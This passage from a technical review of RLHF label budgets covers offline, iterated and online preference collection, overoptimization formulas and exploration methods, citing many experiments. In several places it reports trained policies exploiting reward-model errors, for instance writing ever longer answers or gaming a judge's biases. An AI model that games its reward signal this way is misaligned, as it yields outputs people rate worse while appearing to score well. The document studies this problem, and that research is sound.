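The theory also predicts that the gold reward plateaus, whereas in practice it peaks and then falls. In the ranking method, the proxy reward is exactly the average gold reward given the labels, so optimizing it harder never lowers the gold reward on average. A team can use the formula to estimate roughly when more optimization stops being useful, but not when a flawed reward model will start to make the policy worse.

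### A test with 300,000 simulated comparisons

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them about coding. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each. The researchers paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model chose the winner of each. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

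With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The lower figures came from noisy labels. These were drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed about a third of the judgments.

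These results are good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first setting and fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With error-free labels, statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies but did not distinguish the two curves for the smallest. The curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and diverge slowly after that. If both curves matched the data at those two points, a further hundredfold increase in labels would add 59% of the improvement between them under √(log M), and 74% under log M.

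The experiment also does not confirm the label counts in the table. Each fitted curve had a free starting level and a free slope, so the fits test the shape of the growth but not its size. The results suggest that the table's minimums are much too low for practical use. Best-of-n with 8,192 answers reaches only 8 nats, for which the minimum is about 1,500 comparisons, but the gold reward kept improving as the number of comparisons rose to 300,000. The upper limit could explain this only if p were below about 0.005.

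The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The gains therefore reflect a wider range of prompts as well as more labels. A team that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see smaller gains.

Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or train a policy. Their second optimization method, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, reweighted the same 8,192 sampled answers by their proxy rewards. It gave nearly the same results as best-of-n, but it could not produce the unfamiliar answers that a trained policy might.

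### Independent rewards and real reward models

The theory's least realistic assumption is that the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another. If that were true, the experiment should have failed. The test prompts were new, so none of the test answers had appeared in a comparison, and the labels would have been uninformative about them. Even on the training prompts, each answer appeared in only one comparison. With independent rewards, the winner of a single comparison is on average only 0.56σ better than a random answer, and adding more such pairs would not increase that gain.

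The proxies improved because they learned things that carry over between answers, such as what a correct explanation or a clear layout looks like. The theory represents this only loosely, through p. The close fit therefore supports the logarithmic curve as a description of the data, but not the theory's explanation for the curve's shape.

Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, describe a model at the opposite extreme. The reward is a weighted sum of features computed by a language model, and the labels are used to estimate the weights. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 of these features. Because all answers share the same weights, every label helps to score every answer. The errors in the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of labels, so four times as many labels would halve the errors. The number of labels needed would not have to grow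 exponentially with KL divergence. But this works only if the labeled comparisons vary all the features that matter, and a policy can develop features that hardly appear in the labeled answers. Real reward models probably fall between the two extremes.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed matters less for the upper limit, because the proof works for any distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. But the assumption does affect how fast the best of n answers improves as n grows. If the upper tail were exponential, making excellent answers more common than a normal distribution implies, the best answer would improve with log n instead of √(log n). Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four test prompts and found that in all four, the longer tail was among the bad answers.

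The theorem also applies only when the team chooses its pairs without knowing the rewards, as in offline collection. A team that labels answers from an improved policy, or uses earlier labels to decide what to compare next, may need fewer labels.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A team with a fixed budget can spread its labels over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared these choices using 11,000 mathematics questions. They trained some reward models on every question, varying the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. They trained others on 40 solutions per question, varying the number of questions from about 1,400 to all 11,000. The smallest dataset of each kind contained about 55,000 solutions.

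Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently gave better best-of-n results than those with more solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model was used to pick from 64 answers rather than 4, so prompt variety seems to matter more as optimization pressure increases. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, and the pattern may not hold for people's preferences about writing or advice. Still, the result suggests that 300 comparisons per prompt, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, is not the best use of 300,000 labels.

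Hou and colleagues also found that PPO benefited much less from a good reward model than best-of-n did. When they trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then leveled off, while the proxy reward kept rising. A label budget based on best-of-n may therefore overestimate the gains from policy training.

More prompts help a reward model only if they come with labels. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million unlabeled prompts to the 1 million they already used for policy training, and saw no improvement. Their reward model compared each new answer with a reference answer, and on about 90% of the new prompts it rated the policy's answer higher. The researchers read the highest-scoring answers and found that many were worse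 than the references and that the policy had exploited the reward model. The extra prompts let the policy optimize further but did not correct the reward model's errors.

### Returns to larger preference datasets

Most other studies of dataset size measure how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels, because that takes much less compute than training policies. Higher agreement does not always produce a better policy, as the earlier results for reasoning reward models suggest. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often, but judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. For some reasoning judges, a checkpoint from partway through training also produced better policies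 than a later, more accurate one. Rising accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that more labels will support more optimization.

Small models and simple tasks can stop benefiting from more labels quite early. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with only 125 million parameters had an average accuracy on human preferences of 60.4% with a tenth of the dataset, 65.6% with four-tenths, and 64.9% with half. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that receives written criteria for each comparison. It improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, but hardly at all between 3,000 and 20,000. The criteria probably provided much of the information it would otherwise have had to learn from labels.

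Larger models can learn from far more data on some kinds of judgment. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. The models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers throughout training. Only the largest model improved consistently on questions with a correct answer. More data did not help models of any size judge subjective preferences.

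The best dataset size also depended on the judge. The 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 256 answers. On one benchmark, whose AI judge tended to favor longer answers, results were best after 600,000 training pairs. On another, whose judge had instructions to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. More training had made the reward model less likely to pick long answers, which hurt on the first benchmark and helped on the second.

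*WorldPM* also offers a possible reason for slow returns. Early in training, the model already judged about 82% of pairs correctly when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then barely changed, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model learned almost at once that people usually prefer longer answers, and after that it improved mainly on the exceptions. A policy exploits the model's errors on exceptions of this kind when it learns to write ever longer answers.

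Votes collected for other purposes can replace some purpose-made labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without the StackExchange training. On a test of resistance to misleading answers, the model's accuracy was 86.6% with that training and 78.9% without it. A model fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons without the StackExchange data scored 83.4%. However, the larger dataset gave better results when the reward models were used to select answers for a general chat benchmark.

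Comparisons can also provide information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that learns this strength, partly from how much people agree. On one benchmark, the method matched the final accuracy of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with about 30% fewer comparisons. Under the √(log M) curve, this reduction would increase the achievable gain only slightly, but a team would still have fewer labels to buy.

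Careful labeling can matter more than the number of labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets to their small original dataset did not improve results. When they filtered and corrected the comparisons first, results improved as the dataset grew. Trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the total, their 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

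In another test, human labels improved a reward model more when the labelers had more help. The model's average benchmark score was 71.0 at the start. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labelers also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, run code and consult other models.

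## Collecting new labels in rounds

The limits in the previous section apply to offline collection, and a team that collects labels in rounds may do better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a single pass. Each round takes time and money, so a team needs to know how much each one adds.

### One round, step by step

In each round of iterated collection, people label pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the team trains a new reward model and then a new policy. The team collects no new answers from older policies because it already has labels on their earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines the remaining decisions, mainly which labels to train the reward model on and which version of the policy to start training from.

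### What k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues extended their equation for reinforcement learning to several rounds. A single run that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches a gold reward of d(α − β log d). Suppose a team divides the same distance into k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each step then adds:

(d/k) (α − β log(d/k))

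Multiplying by k gives the total:

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Working in rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. This gain depends on β, the coefficient linked to extrapolation errors, but not on α, which is linked to noise, so new rounds do not correct for inconsistent labels.

Take an invented case with α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, which is 100 nats. A single run with these values peaks at d = 10.3, so one round has almost nothing left to gain. If every round needs a full set of 50,000 labels, the formula gives:

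| Rounds | Length of each step | Predicted gold reward | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 400,000 |
| 16 | 0.625 | 11.4 | 800,000 |

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the cost but always adds 2.1 points, so the second round adds 2.1 points and the fifth adds 0.7.

The last row cannot be right, because its gold reward is above 10. Fresh labels can at best remove all extrapolation errors, which would eliminate the β term and leave a gold reward of αd, or 10. The formula fails here because each step is shorter than 1, which makes the logarithm negative and turns the β term from a loss into a gain. The single-run equation is unreliable at short distances, where its slope becomes infinite, and dividing a run into many small steps relies on that part of the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that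 the result holds only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not measure.

The formula also makes two assumptions. One is that α and β stay the same in every round, which means each new reward model is as accurate near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy. This is probably optimistic, because better answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, trained on all their helpfulness data, on three sets of human comparisons. It picked the answer people preferred 74% of the time when the answers came from the initial models, 70% when they were chosen by best-of-n, and 67% when they came from later RLHF policies.

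The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. A step of distance 2.5 is 6.25 nats. Four such steps must take the policy to a distance of 10, which is 100 nats, rather than to the 25 nats obtained by adding the nats of each step. This happens only if every round pushes the policy in roughly the same direction.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on repeated rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for testing RLHF methods. They then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

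After one round, the gold reward dropped sharply beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances whichever labels the researchers used, as long as they restarted the policy from its original version. In every setup, gains flattened after three rounds and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Logarithmic growth would produce roughly this flattening, since log k rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But the experiment does not test Gao and colleagues' formula directly, because in the most successful version the policy went back to its starting point each round instead of continuing from where the last round ended, and the reward model trained on a growing set of labels.

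The experiment was also very short of labels. Its first round had 1,000 comparisons, half the minimum that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. The setups differ too much for that threshold to apply exactly, but a reward model trained on so few comparisons was probably much worse than it could have been with more. Some of the improvement across rounds may have come from more labels rather than fresher ones.

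### Keeping the old labels

Wolf and colleagues compared training each new reward model on all the labels so far, only the newest labels, or a sample drawn from all rounds that was no larger than one round's labels. Using all the labels gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as each of the other two, so its advantage probably came mostly from its size. Keeping old labels still makes sense, because a team has already paid for them and training on them again takes more computation but no more human work. But the difference in size makes it hard to tell from this comparison whether fresh labels are worth more than old ones, and the version with only the newest labels had just four random seeds.

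Bai and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels more directly in 2022, using human comparisons. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their initial models, and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial models, best-of-n selection and later RLHF policies. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The result comes from a single pair of runs, and the prompts for policy training also differed, because many came from the comparison data. Still, it is good evidence that when the number of labels is fixed, some should go to answers from later policies.

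Old labels also help a reward model keep what it has learned. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), a reward model trained only on new comparisons from the updated policy became slightly less accurate, and the researchers suggest that including older data prevents this forgetting. Theoretical work often assumes that labels from all rounds are pooled. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyzes a process that collects a fixed number of new comparisons each round and uses all the data so far in every update.

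A team could instead keep its old reward models and combine them. Wolf and colleagues found that with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights from all rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone, and worse than pooling the labels. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Running several reward models takes more memory and computation during policy training, so pooling the labels is still simpler.

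### Where each round restarts

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the original policy, the latest policy, and a blend of the latest policy's weights with the weights from the start of the previous round.

Returning to the original policy was the safest choice. When the policy continued from its latest version, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made its answers less varied, which left the new reward model fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending led to steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but it did not correct the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

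Gao and colleagues' formula assumes training continues from the latest policy, which was the riskiest choice in this experiment. Restarting avoids that risk, but each new policy must cover the whole distance from the starting point again. Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how much the policy can improve.

Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they continued from the latest policy, even though they reused old labels. They used a much stronger KL penalty and measured it from the policy at the start of each stage. Wolf and colleagues let each round run far past its peak, so the next round often began with a damaged policy. Continuing may be reasonable for a team that stops each round early, but a team that has already trained too long is better off restarting.

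### Updating a click model without new clicks

*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an updated reward model with a fixed one over several rounds in a study of Baidu's AI assistant. The assistant suggests further queries after it answers a question. The researchers trained a click model on 14 days of logs to predict which suggestions users would click, then used its predictions as the training signal for a policy with 21 billion parameters.

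In one version, the researchers retrained the click model before every round. In the other, they kept the first click model throughout. The results for general query suggestions were:

| Click model | Click-through gain at first | Click-through gain after further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Updated each round | 63.05% | 70.50% |
| Fixed | 63.05% | 64.08% |

The gains are relative to the model before this training. The updated click model added 7.45 points, while the fixed one added only 1.03. Progress stopped after the third round, and on a second task, which offered suggestions for creative writing, the gain fell from 30.72% to 30.11%.

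Min and colleagues collected no new clicks between rounds, so this is not evidence for collecting fresh feedback. Instead, they reweighted the same 14 days of logs each time to suit the current policy, much as Ackermann and colleagues did with human preferences. They also capped the weights so that no suggestion could count for too much.

The study therefore shows that a team can get more from old feedback by refitting its reward model as the policy changes. The plateau after three rounds may mean that the reward model had little left to learn from the old clicks, in which case new clicks might have brought further gains. The plateau does not show that rounds with fresh labels also stop helping after three rounds.

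### When retraining reinforces mistakes

New labels do not always correct a reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a policy's answers affect the next reward model by becoming its training data. Ordinary policy training does not account for this effect. When a policy exploits the reward model's errors, retraining on the resulting answers can strengthen those errors.

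They demonstrated this in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model. The policy first moved toward the best possible behavior, then drifted away from it, even though the reward model kept receiving correct scores. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network improved the results substantially. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples, so discarding old data may have contributed to the failure.

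Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that lowers an answer's score if training on that answer would make the reward model rate it lower. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter policy over 500 short rounds. When the correction used the labeler's true preferences, the corrected policy won 63.2% of decided comparisons against one trained in the ordinary way. In practice, a team would have to estimate the correction from changes in the reward model, and that version won only 54.6%. These small experiments suggest that a team should check whether its reward model is large enough before paying for more rounds, though they don't show how common the problem is in large systems.

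### Dividing a fixed budget

Most teams have a fixed number of labels to spend, so more rounds mean fewer labels in each. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, tested this trade-off with a 2-billion-parameter model, 10,000 prompts per task and labels from a small reward model. They trained the policy with DPO and kept the total number of labels the same. In some versions, they also moved the KL anchor, the policy from which DPO measures distance, to the version that had written the latest answers. The table gives the share of answers that beat a human-written reference:

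| Label collection | KL anchor | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | Starting policy | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Two phases | Latest labeled policy | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Every training step | Starting policy | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| Every training step | Latest labeled policy | 89.5% | 93.5% |

With the moving anchor, a second phase of labeling provided about half the benefit of labeling at every step (8.2 of 17.5 points on summaries and 6.9 of 11.3 on helpfulness). It is unclear how much of this came from fresh labels, because the anchor moved too. With labeling at every step, moving the anchor accounted for 12.3 points on summaries and 2.9 on helpfulness. The same small reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so human raters might have found smaller gains.

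Splitting a labeling budget into rounds does little harm at first because returns to extra labels diminish quickly. Under the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, training a reward model on 12,500 comparisons instead of 50,000 lowers its ceiling by only about 6%. Pooling labels across rounds shrinks this disadvantage with each round. The main danger is a first round so small that the reward model learns almost nothing. With human labels, a safe minimum is probably several times the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to avoid this.

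Very frequent rounds can also disrupt training. Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they retrained the reward model every 100,000 training samples than every 50,000 or 25,000. PPO uses a separate network to estimate expected reward, and their method restarted this network's training each time the reward model changed. They suspect the network's early estimates were too inaccurate to guide the policy well.

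For a team with 50,000 labels, two to four rounds of roughly equal size therefore seem sensible. Three rounds would allow about 16,000 labels each, with 2,000 left for checks. The case for equal rounds is weaker than the case for multiple rounds, because Bai, Wolf, Xu and their colleagues tested only equal ones. The team should keep all its labels, and should restart from the original policy unless it has good evidence that the latest policy is sound.

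The kind of answers worth labeling may also change during training. In experiments with DPO, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) found that varied answers helped most while a model was still learning basic preferences, and high-quality answers helped more later. This suggests labeling a wide range of answers in the first round and answers from the improved policy in later rounds.

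### Knowing when a new round is due

A team can use some of its reserved labels to check whether the reward model still works on the current policy's answers. With 500 fresh comparisons and about 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 5-point drop would probably be real. The drop can be much larger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models matched only about 55–60% of labels in later batches of one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another (guessing would give 50%).

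A reward model can be less accurate on new answers because they are harder to tell apart, even if the model is not stale. This happened with Bai and colleagues' final reward model, which was least accurate on answers from the later policies even though it had trained on labels from all three sources. A team should also measure how often two people agree on the new pairs. If people agree about as often as before but the reward model's accuracy has fallen, the model needs new labels. If both have fallen by similar amounts, new labels will probably help less.

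A more direct test is to have people compare the current policy's answers with those of a version saved earlier in the same round. If the proxy reward has risen since then but people choose the newer answers only about half the time, the reward model is no longer a useful guide. The team should go back to the best saved version and use it to write the next round's answers. The team can add these comparisons to its training data, as long as it sets aside new ones for the next check.

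## Collecting labels continuously and choosing which to ask for

When a team collects labels in rounds, its labels are getting old by the end of each round. The team can shorten the rounds until it is collecting labels throughout training. It can also use the reward model to decide which answers people should compare next.

### Early comparisons with offline collection

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the value of continuous labels by training some agents only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These agents had the usual number of simulated labels, 700 for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game, but they did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The policy was maximizing a reward model that had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

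With language models, the benefit depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained pairs of policies on equal numbers of human labels, one with offline and one with online collection, and asked people to compare the results:

| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid story continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
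| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries instead of 64%. Either figure compares just two training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. On the same task, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The results for story continuations are easier to explain, because going from 5,000 to 20,000 labels did not help there either. The reward model probably had few errors left for fresh labels to correct.

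### The benefit of training on the policy's own answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran a more controlled comparison. They relabeled four public preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs, using IPO. For the online policy, they first trained a proxy model on the same pairs. The policy then generated new pairs of responses at every step, and the proxy chose the preferred response in each.

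Both policies therefore relied on the same gold labels, all collected before training. "Online" here means only that the policy trained on its own current answers. The online policy still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. A team using a direct method such as IPO or DPO can get part of the benefit of online training without buying new labels. A team using PPO already has this benefit, because PPO always trains on the policy's own answers.

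Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap. One was that the online policy sees a wider range of answers. To test this, they shuffled the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, although it had seen the same answers and labels as the online policy. The order mattered because the shuffled pairs no longer matched what the policy was writing when it trained on them.

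Another explanation was that the offline answers were too poor. The researchers had the finished online policy write both answers in every pair, and the gold model labeled them. Training offline on these much better answers improved the starting policy only slightly.

The proxy picked winners more accurately than the offline policy did, but among offline policies, this accuracy had little correlation with the quality of their answers. The online policies picked the winner in the original pairs less than half the time, yet wrote the best answers.

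The last two explanations concerned the training method and the policy's size. The gap remained on most datasets when the policy only imitated winning answers instead of contrasting them with losing ones. It shrank slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In both tests, however, the shuffled data came much closer to matching the online policy, so a wider range of answers may explain more of the gap for larger models and other training methods.

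Offline training did improve when each pair included at least one answer from the starting policy. Pairs with both answers from later policies worked badly, even when one answer was much better than the other. With these direct methods, a policy seems to learn most from comparisons of answers it is already likely to produce.

Other results for direct methods are mixed. In *LIONs* (2024), a model trained offline on 10,000 samples and then online on another 10,000 roughly matched one trained offline on 100,000 when tested on a chat benchmark, but online training did little for scores on knowledge tests. But in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. A fixed external reward model supplied the labels for both DPO methods, and the researchers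 think the online policy learned to exploit its biases. Training on a model's current answers can therefore do harm if the judge is unreliable on those answers, and fresh human labels are one way to keep it reliable.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well the labeled answers represent the answers a policy will write. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers use a certain layout, and training raises that share to 30%. To learn whether people like the layout, the reward model needs comparisons in which exactly one answer uses it. Among 50,000 offline comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the expected number of such comparisons is 50,000 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 100. If the current policy writes the answers instead, 42% of comparisons have exactly one answer with the layout, so about 240 labels are enough to get 100 such comparisons.

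Labels on answers that a policy rarely writes, such as a comparison of two terrible answers it would avoid, also have little effect on its average reward. If the reward model is wrong by 1 point about answers that make up 30% of the policy's output, its estimate of the average is off by 0.3. The same error on 0.1% of the output shifts the estimate by 0.001.

An unlikely answer still matters if training would make it common, either because the reward model scores it too high or because it is excellent. If the score is too high, on-policy labels will reveal the error once the policy starts writing such answers. But if the reward model scores an excellent answer too low, training won't push the policy to write it more often, and on-policy labels may never correct the mistake. Exploration addresses this problem by seeking labels on answers whose quality is uncertain.

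### Continuous updates without collapse

Asghari and colleagues compared offline, iterated and online collection with a fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration, which collects labels continuously and chooses which pair of answers to compare. All four began with the same fine-tuned version of Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters.

Their online algorithm repeats these steps:

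1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated rater compares two of the 16, picked at random.
2. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new labels.
3. The policy trains on each labeled pair, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers.
4. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 more prompts. It trains on the best and worst of these, and on the second best and second worst, without any new labels.

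Each label supports training on about four pairs. For each pair, the reward model estimates the probability p that the first answer would win. The update weights the log probability of the first answer by p − 1/2 and that of the second by 1/2 − p. If p is 0.8, the weights are +0.3 and −0.3. A penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues settled on adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both weights. This gave better results than saving the best version before the collapse or training more slowly to delay it. With an invented value of 0.05, the weights in the example become +0.35 and −0.25. They no longer cancel, so on balance training makes the policy's sampled answers slightly more likely.

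Tang and colleagues' results suggest why this might help. In their experiments, training on pairs made the policy less likely to write the winning answers in the original dataset as well as the losing ones. The policy must then become more likely to write something else, which may be worse than both. The nudge works against this drift.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm.

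### Choosing the pair to label

In the first step, information-directed exploration picks the two of the 16 answers whose label should be most informative for the reward model, instead of picking two at random.

To estimate this, the reward model uses an ensemble of 100 extra heads, small networks that each turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Each head sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Training makes the heads' predictions agree on familiar kinds of answers, but the random networks still make them differ on unfamiliar ones. The heads add less than 5% to the model's size. The policy trains on the scores of a separate main head.

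Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first answer would win, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose all 100 heads predict 0.5 for one pair, while for another pair 50 heads predict 0.1 and 50 predict 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is zero for the first and 0.16 for the second. All the heads rate the answers in the first pair as equally good, so a label on that pair would add little. A label on the second pair would show which half of the heads is closer to the truth.

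One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about getting water from food. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree, so a rater's choice between them would show which sentiment the rater thinks is right.

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, considered ten times as many pairs as they sent for labeling, and sent those on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. They called their measure of uncertainty crude, and three models do give only a rough estimate. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that training a good reward model took far fewer queries when uncertainty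 estimates guided the choice of queries. The language model stayed fixed while the reward model learned.

### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind reduced the number of labels needed two- to fivefold, on narrower sets of prompts. The offline baseline was reasonable because the researchers used a separate set of prompts to pick the best version of the policy from its training run.

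The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including continuous collection, the nudge, the extra training pairs and the choice of comparisons. Online collection with random pairs also did much better than offline collection, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

It is less clear whether the saving would carry over to human raters. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the final policies, and unlike real people, it didn't change its standards or make careless errors. People might make more of those errors on the unusual pairs that the algorithm tends to select.

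The heads also share one language model, so they can all make the same mistake, as the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested often did. If all 100 heads overrate long answers, they will not disagree about length, so the algorithm will not select pairs to check for that error. Randomly chosen pairs would sometimes expose it, so a team trying this method with human labelers could include some in each batch.

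The claim of a thousandfold saving is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rate w after n labels, once for their method and once for offline training:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b makes the win rate approach 100% faster. Setting the two curves equal shows how many offline labels would match n labels under the new method. If the new method's exponent is c times the offline exponent, the saving grows in proportion to n^(c−1).

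A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at 1 million imply that c is about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to c. At 1 million labels, the saving would be about 230-fold if c were 1.8 and about 3,500-fold if c were 2.5.

The thousandfold figure also depends on how offline training would perform with a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. The fitted curve assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training leveled off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the ratio would be meaningless. The experiment supports a saving of about ten times under its own conditions, so a team planning to buy a million labels can't count on them matching a billion offline labels.

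### What theory proves about exploration

Most theoretical work on exploration relies on optimism, which means treating uncertain answers as if they were good. Pessimism, the opposite approach, makes sense when no more labels are coming. When more are coming, an optimistic policy tries the uncertain answer, and a label soon shows whether it was good. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes most recent methods as adding a bonus to a DPO-style objective so that the policy writes more varied answers.

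In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) proved that optimism alone does not guarantee useful comparisons in a simplified problem where the list of answers is fixed and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The existing method VPO measures uncertainty against a fixed baseline but takes both answers in each comparison from the current policy.

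Suppose there are three answers. A has a reward of 1 and is also the baseline, while B and C have rewards of 0. Before anyone has labeled A, the algorithm cannot tell how B and C compare with it, so optimism favors writing B and C. The rater then compares B with C, which reveals nothing about A. Li and Yan prove that with a probability of at least 16%, the policy's objective (reward minus KL penalty) stays at least 0.5 below its best possible value for this many rounds:

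½ exp(r_max/β)

Here r_max is the highest reward the algorithm allows for, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy can stay stuck for 11,000 rounds if r_max/β is 10, and for about 240 million if it is 20.

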